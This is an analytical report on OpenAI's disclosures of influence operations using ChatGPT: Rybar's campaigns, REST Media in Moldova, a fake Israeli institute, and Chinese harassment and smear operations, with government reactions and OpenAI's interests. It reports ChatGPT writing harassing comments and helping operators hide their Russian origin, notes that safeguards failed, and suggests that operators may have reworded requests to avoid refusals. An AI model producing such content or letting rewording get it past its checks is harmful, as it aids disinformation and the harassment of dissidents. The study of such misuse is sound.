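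Disinfo Digest's *Rybar. „Prywatny” wykonawca rosyjskich operacji wpływu* (2026), by a Polish foundation that studies disinformation, argues that Rybar matters because the same team can publish openly under a well-known brand that attracts readers and also prepare material for outlets that hide their connection to Rybar. OpenAI's findings closely fit this description.

### One prompt, seven tweets

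On one occasion the main user got seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account, and gave figures for the most-seen and the least-seen:

| | Most-seen tweet | Least-seen tweet | Ratio (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | Over 150,000 | 57 | 2,630 |
| Account's followers, 26 January 2026 | Over 600,000 | 827 | 725 |
| Views per follower | 0.25 | 0.07 | 3.6 |

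OpenAI concluded that how many people saw each tweet probably depended more on the account's follower count than on AI having written it. The figures fit this, since one account had about 725 times as many followers as the other, which leaves only a 3.6-fold difference in views to explain. Reposts, timing, X's recommendations or better wording could easily account for that. So could the choice of tweets, because picking the most-seen and the least-seen is likely to pair a lucky tweet with an unlucky one.

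But the comparison can't show whether AI authorship helped or hurt, because ChatGPT wrote both tweets. If the large account's tweets usually get 300,000 views, ChatGPT's text did half as well as normal, but if they usually get 75,000, it did twice as well. A fairer test would compare these tweets with others from the same accounts, ideally ones that a person is known to have written.

Two accounts are too few to establish a general rule about followers and views, and OpenAI did not give follower counts for the other four. But the batch does show that AI-written text can reach a large audience when an account with many followers posts it, and that the same prompt can also produce a tweet almost nobody sees. This helps explain why the posts against Takaichi, many of them from brand-new accounts, drew little attention. Even at 0.25 views per follower, an account with 20 followers would get five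 views.

AI may have helped Rybar in ways that views per tweet don't measure. A network publishing in 28 languages needs a lot of translation, and a model can write seven differently worded comments in seconds. OpenAI published nothing that shows how much time or money this saved.

### The proposals for Africa

The main user also turned to ChatGPT for business documents. One was a list, to be translated into English, of services Rybar could offer unnamed clients. The services included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers.

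In another prompt, a user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The team would work online, build a network of local agents and organise large events. Other prompts discussed an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, contained questions about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and outlined options for Madagascar, including inflaming protests.

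The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. By DFRLab's figures, Rybar's entire budget is about $575,000 a year (12 × $47,900), so one client accepting the proposal could have doubled the size of the business. The figure may have been an opening bid, or it may have covered local agents and events that Rybar had never paid for.

OpenAI could not identify any activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals. This is moderate evidence that the large events did not happen, since somebody would probably have photographed or reported them, but very weak evidence that there were no local agents, since agents would have tried to stay out of sight. The proposals are also poor evidence of what Rybar can do, because they described work it hoped to sell, while the Chinese status reports at least claimed to describe finished work.

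OpenAI did not say how ChatGPT replied to these requests and mentioned no refusals. The lack of any reported refusal is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's refusal to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, since inflaming protests in Madagascar could get people hurt. The user may have worded the requests in more harmless terms, or asked only for translation and editing.

### REST Media

The same user occasionally promoted REST Media, which presented itself as an independent news outlet. It appeared in late June 2025, three months before Moldova's parliamentary election, and attacked the country's pro-European government. DFRLab linked it to Rybar in September 2025.

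The best evidence linking REST to Rybar was apparently left by mistake in the metadata of several images on the REST website. It showed that someone had saved the images in a folder named "REST" inside a folder with "Rybar" in its name. A hoaxer could have planted this, but the metadata of a few images would have been an odd place to put it.

DFRLab's server evidence is weaker than it first appears. Of 26,483 Russian websites at the same hosting company, only 12 (0.045 per cent) used a particular file-transfer program, including two Rybar sites and REST. But all 12 had identical settings, and one was a women's forum, so the settings may have come with the software. The shared program is still some evidence of a link between Rybar and REST, but it isn't enough by itself.

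OpenAI's logs also support the link. In August 2025, before DFRLab published, the main user pasted into ChatGPT a REST article that accused Germany of building up an influence network in Moldova, and asked it to write comments about the article. Three Telegram channels then posted three of the comments, each with a link to the article.

These comments probably added little to REST's audience. DFRLab examined data from August and early September in which posts about REST's coverage of Moldova drew 3.11 million views. Telegram accounted for 2,340 of those views (less than 0.1 per cent), and nearly all the rest came from one TikTok video and its reposts. The data may not have included the three channels OpenAI found, but those channels would have needed an enormous audience to raise Telegram's share much. On X, two pro-Kremlin influencers drew more than 700,000 views with four posts, and neither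 DFRLab nor OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had written them.

REST returned after it was exposed. A later issue of gnidaproject's *Disinformation update* describes its "takedown and reincarnation". Rybar does not appear to have answered OpenAI's allegations in public. The Insider's *OpenAI blocks network of accounts linked to the Russian pro-war Telegram channel*, one of the few news stories devoted to the ban, includes no comment from Rybar.

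### The fake institute of August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI exposed Russian operators who were promoting a fake research institute, the "International Burke Institute". It was a new brand, whereas Rybar's was already established. The institute claimed to be an expert community in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

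Besides promotional posts, ChatGPT wrote replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, and the operators told it to remove any hint that they were Russian. The operators were less careful elsewhere. An article on the website referred to Germany's three-party "traffic-light" coalition as the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. ChatGPT made the profile picture for a Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet, but the channel's description included the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

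Typical posts got few views. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### The ratings

OpenAI placed Fish Food at the top end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale. It left the Chinese case unrated, but the other operations make a useful comparison:

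| Operation | Audience of its own accounts | Furthest spread OpenAI reported | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | 1.4 million on Rybar's main channel | Many communities on X and Telegram | 3, top end |
| Trolling Stone | A few hundred followers on a typical Facebook page | Argentine news websites | 4, low end |
| No Bell | About 3,000 followers on its largest Facebook page | African news websites | 4, low end |
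| International Burke Institute | 10,000–20,000 on a typical Telegram channel | Some signs of real readers | 3, low end |

Rybar had by far the largest audience of the operations, but "No Bell" got a higher rating. This was mainly because African news sites had published articles by a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who almost certainly doesn't exist, while OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet amplify Rybar's ChatGPT content. The scale gives higher ratings to operations that spread to new places, and Rybar could reach a great many people without doing so.

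Fish Food's rating also depends on what counts as part of the operation. DFRLab found that Vlad Filat, a former prime minister of Moldova, had shared a REST article. Repetition by a prominent politician characterizes Category 5 operations, so REST as a whole might deserve a higher rating than the comments ChatGPT wrote to promote it.

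## How governments, targets and commentators responded

Rybar does not appear to have responded to OpenAI publicly, but the Chinese government did within a day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told a regular news conference on 26 February 2026 that she was "not familiar with what you mentioned" and saw no basis for the accusation, Bloomberg reported.

The denial is hardly evidence either way, because Beijing would probably have said much the same whether or not the accusation was true. In 2023 it rejected American charges against 34 police officers, which were published in far more detail. Mao may well have been truthful about not knowing the case, since a diplomat has no obvious reason to know about a provincial police unit's posts on Pixiv. Her reply, as Bloomberg quoted it, did not dispute any particular finding.

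The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English transcript of the briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* (2026), covers the German chancellor's visit, Iran and North Korea but does not include the exchange. Its absence casts little doubt on the quotation, because a ministry can edit its own transcript and a news agency has little reason to invent such a bland answer.

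A second denial, from China's embassy in Washington, probably concerned different research. *Digital shadows over Tokyo* (2026), from the Nepali news site Khabarhub, covers both OpenAI's report and FDD's study of the accounts that attacked Takaichi around the February election. It quotes the embassy as calling the findings "groundless" and saying that Beijing opposes the use of fake accounts to manipulate public opinion. The embassy had already called FDD's study "groundless", so Khabarhub was most likely repeating that reply.

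### Li Ying's team

The people behind Li Ying's X account wrote in their *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the report confirmed what overseas dissidents had "experienced for years", namely that the CCP was using AI for cyberattacks and online harassment.

OpenAI's evidence supports the part about harassment, which Li had already documented in much more detail. It supports the claim about years of AI-driven attacks less well. The user described the use of AI for monitoring and content creation, but DeepSeek-R1, one of the models the user named, came out more than two years after the attacks on Li began. Li's experiment with Xi Jinping's picture suggests that software was choosing the replies, but that doesn't require a language model. OpenAI did not report that AI had written any of the insults.

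The team also attributed thousands of fake accounts and more than 300 overseas platforms to a single province, although OpenAI gave these figures for the operations as a whole. Their claim that this was no "ordinary hacker group or spontaneous online mob" is better supported, since the 2023 complaint against Chinese police officers and Meta's research on Spamouflage both point to organised work. Even if dissidents learned little from OpenAI's report, it can help them when they complain to a platform about impostors or mass false reports, because they can now cite a large technology company that has described the same tactics.

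Operators also targeted people other than the dissidents named in February. In June, OpenAI disclosed that the data centre cluster had asked ChatGPT for public information about Li and had tried to harass the Chinese political commentators Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi and the X account @SydneyDaddy1. OpenAI did not date these requests, so they can't be used to judge whether the February publicity deterred the operators.

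### Tokyo's reaction

Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said at a regular briefing on Friday 27 February that the "situation threatens the very foundations of democracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances* (2026). Khabarhub dates his comments to 27 January, which can't be right because he was responding to a report that came out a month later.

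*Press Conferences by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2026), the official schedule from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, supports the February date. It lists two briefings by Kihara on Friday 27 February. A deputy had taken both briefings the day before, so these were Kihara's first chance to comment after publication.

Kihara also called foreign influence operations a national security threat that could undermine free elections and a free press, according to Khabarhub. This remark was about such operations in general, and it doesn't show that Japan had its own evidence about the October campaign or that anyone in the government had checked OpenAI's.

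A spokesperson for Takaichi's office told reporters that the authorities knew of suspicious foreign-linked social media activity around Japan's elections. That sounds more like a response to FDD's study than to OpenAI's report, since the user's campaign began in October and Japan voted in February.

The Japanese government had more pressing disputes with Beijing that week than a smear campaign that hardly anyone had seen. China had just banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, to 40 Japanese entities. A deputy chief cabinet secretary called this "completely unacceptable and deeply regrettable". The smear campaign was still useful as an example of Chinese pressure.

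Some coverage also made the campaign sound more successful than the evidence supports. The Washington Examiner wrote that Chinese law enforcement had reportedly flooded political offices with emails from invented foreign residents. The user had proposed such emails, but nobody has shown that any politician received one.

### Japan's intelligence reforms

On the day Kihara spoke, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party approved plans for a stronger intelligence bureau and a compulsory register of people who act for foreign governments. The plans long predated OpenAI's report.

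Takaichi's party and its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, had agreed on a national intelligence council in October 2025, just before she took office, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Moves to Centralize Intelligence amid Mounting Strategic Challenges*. *Diet Enacts a Bill for National Intelligence Council* (2026), a personal blog post, describes the register as part of the same deal. Takaichi had already made the council a priority in both of her party leadership campaigns of the previous two years, she recalls in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Prime Minister Takaichi spoke to the press regarding the act*.

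The lower house passed the council bill in late April and the upper house on 27 May, with support from the coalition and the opposition Democratic Party for the People, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Establish National Intelligence Council* (2026). Takaichi did not mention OpenAI when she spoke to reporters about the new law.

The report could still have helped the government argue for the reform. Nippon.com lists social media influence operations among the reasons for it, alongside Chinese export restrictions, cyberattacks and poor cooperation between Japanese agencies. But the law followed the coalition's original proposal with few changes, so there is little sign that anything published in February altered its content.

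By early November 2026, only the first of the coalition's four main intelligence proposals had become law:

| Proposal | Status | Possible use against a campaign like October's |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence council and secretariat | Law since 27 May 2026 | Could bring together signs noticed by different agencies |
| Register of foreign agents | Before an expert panel | Might cover Japanese influencers who knowingly worked for the operation |
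| Wider anti-espionage law | Under consideration | Depends on the offences it creates |
| Separate foreign intelligence agency | Under consideration | Could gather information about the people in China |

The council brings together the prime minister and nine other senior members of the government, including the foreign, justice and defence ministers. Its secretariat will coordinate intelligence previously scattered among the police, the foreign and defence ministries, and other bodies. If several politicians received suspicious emails about immigration, for example, and someone reported them, the secretariat would be better able to notice the pattern.

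Takaichi told reporters that the law does not increase the risk to privacy because it only governs relations between government agencies. If that is all it does, it also doesn't help the government make X or Pixiv remove fake accounts faster. Nippon.com is more concerned about privacy, noting that parliament has no dedicated committee to oversee the intelligence services and that the government has shown little enthusiasm for safeguards.

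The foreign agent register is further off. The government presented its proposals to the expert panel on 26 October, according to News On Japan's *Japan Plans New Laws to Strengthen Intelligence Capabilities*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Japan proposes ‘foreign agent’ registry to counter interference from abroad* (2026), citing the news agency Kyodo, reports that a bill with penalties could reach parliament in 2027. Japan was still considering the system on 2 November, according to the headline of Nippon.com's *Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents* (2026).

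Police officers in China who run fake Japanese accounts would not register under the law. It could matter more for the unnamed influencers the operation claimed to have approached. An influencer who had to declare work for a foreign government might refuse it, but only if the operators admitted whom they worked for.

### Data centres and American politics

OpenAI's June report on Chinese accounts became part of a domestic political dispute in the United States. One of its two cases involved posts that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, a complaint that many Americans share.

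John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, responded on the day of publication. In the committee's statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), he acknowledged "legitimate questions about data centers" but accused the CCP of exploiting American openness to divide people. According to the statement, the campaigns received no authentic engagement. OpenAI made the slightly weaker claim that neither campaign appeared to have gained much authentic engagement.

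In mid-May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, had already made the broader claim that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists were working together to stop data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a story by the public broadcaster NPR, found that the institute offered little direct evidence. Several of the groups it named denied any Chinese funding or involvement.

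Several Republican members of Congress also wrote to the Trump administration about alleged foreign campaigns to slow American AI, according to The Next Web (2026). They sent the letter in the first ten days of June, so OpenAI's report, published on the 10th, probably didn't prompt it, but the report did give them something to cite. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to fuel such claims.

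Linvill, the Clemson researcher who tracks Spamouflage, told NPR "We haven't found much" when asked about evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that a small group of accounts tried to join an existing argument and failed to attract attention. That finding does not show that China was behind the opposition to data centres.

Politicians and companies could use a small, unsuccessful operation to discredit people with ordinary worries about their electricity bills. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns, but it also called data centres "a foundation of US technological leadership", which readers have good reason to treat as advocacy.

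### OpenAI's own interests

OpenAI's threat reports can help it sell products and promote policies. The June report opens with a commitment to building "democratic AI" and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", meaning the use of AI for surveillance, censorship and control. In the February report, OpenAI had described its work more modestly, as building AI tools that help people solve hard problems.

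Baker had already made the political argument in the newsletter that accompanied the February report. Under the heading "AI for DC", she wrote that the advantage in AI would go partly to "whoever sets the defaults", meaning norms, safeguards and accountability. If American politicians see AI as a contest between democracies and China, they have a reason to support the leading American companies, including OpenAI.

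The February case also reflected well on ChatGPT, which had refused to plan a smear campaign. Bloomberg made that refusal its headline and pointed out that the news came just after OpenAI's rival Anthropic had loosened a prominent safety commitment. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the date because of Anthropic's change, and it had been publishing such reports for two years.

The report reflected worse on Chinese competitors than on OpenAI. Its summary mentions "locally-deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones", and the case study names DeepSeek and Qwen. Readers could conclude that Chinese models are used for repression while American ones refuse to assist with it. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in the body of the report that it could not confirm that the user's colleagues had tried these models.

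OpenAI had a more direct conflict of interest in June, when it published evidence that some of the criticism of data centres was Chinese propaganda. The Next Web called the timing convenient because OpenAI was pushing hard for data centre construction.

OpenAI also investigated a set of X accounts that, from late 2025, claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that this had damaged their lives. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false" and judged that the accounts probably belonged to the same network as the tariff cluster. One of these accounts had reposted a text that the cluster made with ChatGPT, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours.

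These links are reasonable evidence of coordination, especially because all the accounts quoting that post looked fake. OpenAI's argument about motive is weaker. It noted that the campaign coincided with new American tariffs and followed a party meeting that made AI an industrial priority. It also compared itself to the rare-earth mining companies that Spamouflage had attacked in 2022. Tension between the United States and China was so common in late 2025 that almost any campaign would have coincided with some of it.

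It is harder for outsiders to assess how OpenAI selects cases, because only OpenAI knows which operations it left out. If it published cases from America's rivals more readily than cases from allies or paying customers, readers would get a distorted idea of who misuses AI. Its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, included an operation from Israel, which is evidence against a simple rule of sparing American allies but doesn't show how OpenAI treats everyone else.

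A commentary on the National Education Policy Center's website argues that blaming malicious users shifts accountability away from OpenAI, which built the technology they misuse. OpenAI might reply that such users would turn to DeepSeek instead, but the commentary says that OpenAI provides a convenient tool and pushed the rest of the industry to develop similar ones.

This criticism is weaker in the Takaichi case, where ChatGPT refused to help with the plan and the campaign went ahead anyway. It applies better to the June report, in which ChatGPT wrote comments harassing Chinese dissidents. OpenAI's own safeguards also failed in that case, and a report that concentrates on the operators can make that failure look secondary.

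Outsiders can check some of OpenAI's evidence, which is the best answer to suspicions that its motives were commercial. OpenAI named the hashtag against Takaichi, the website aimed at dissidents and several of the accounts it examined. It also linked to the free tool it used to find when the Bluesky impostor accounts were created, and to the Voice of America report on false notices of Jie Lijian's death.

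OpenAI also published findings that made the threat look smaller, such as the tiny view counts for the posts against Takaichi. It could have left those figures out if it had only wanted to frighten politicians. Baker, however, gave her Washington readers a more alarming interpretation of the same weak results, telling them that limited engagement was "not the point".

Public posts cannot answer every doubt, because OpenAI has not released the logs. Readers have to take its word for the user's link to the police and for the paraphrases of the status reports. OpenAI's interests are a much stronger reason to doubt those claims than to doubt the existence of the posts or the broader finding that Chinese police harass critics abroad, which American prosecutors and the targets had described years earlier.

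Platforms can provide a further check because they have their own data. In June, OpenAI wrote that X appeared to have suspended all the accounts that quoted the unrelated post, independently of OpenAI's assessment. This supports OpenAI's judgement that the accounts were fake, including those complaining about stolen ChatGPT data. It doesn't show that their operators were Chinese, since X suspends fake accounts from many countries.
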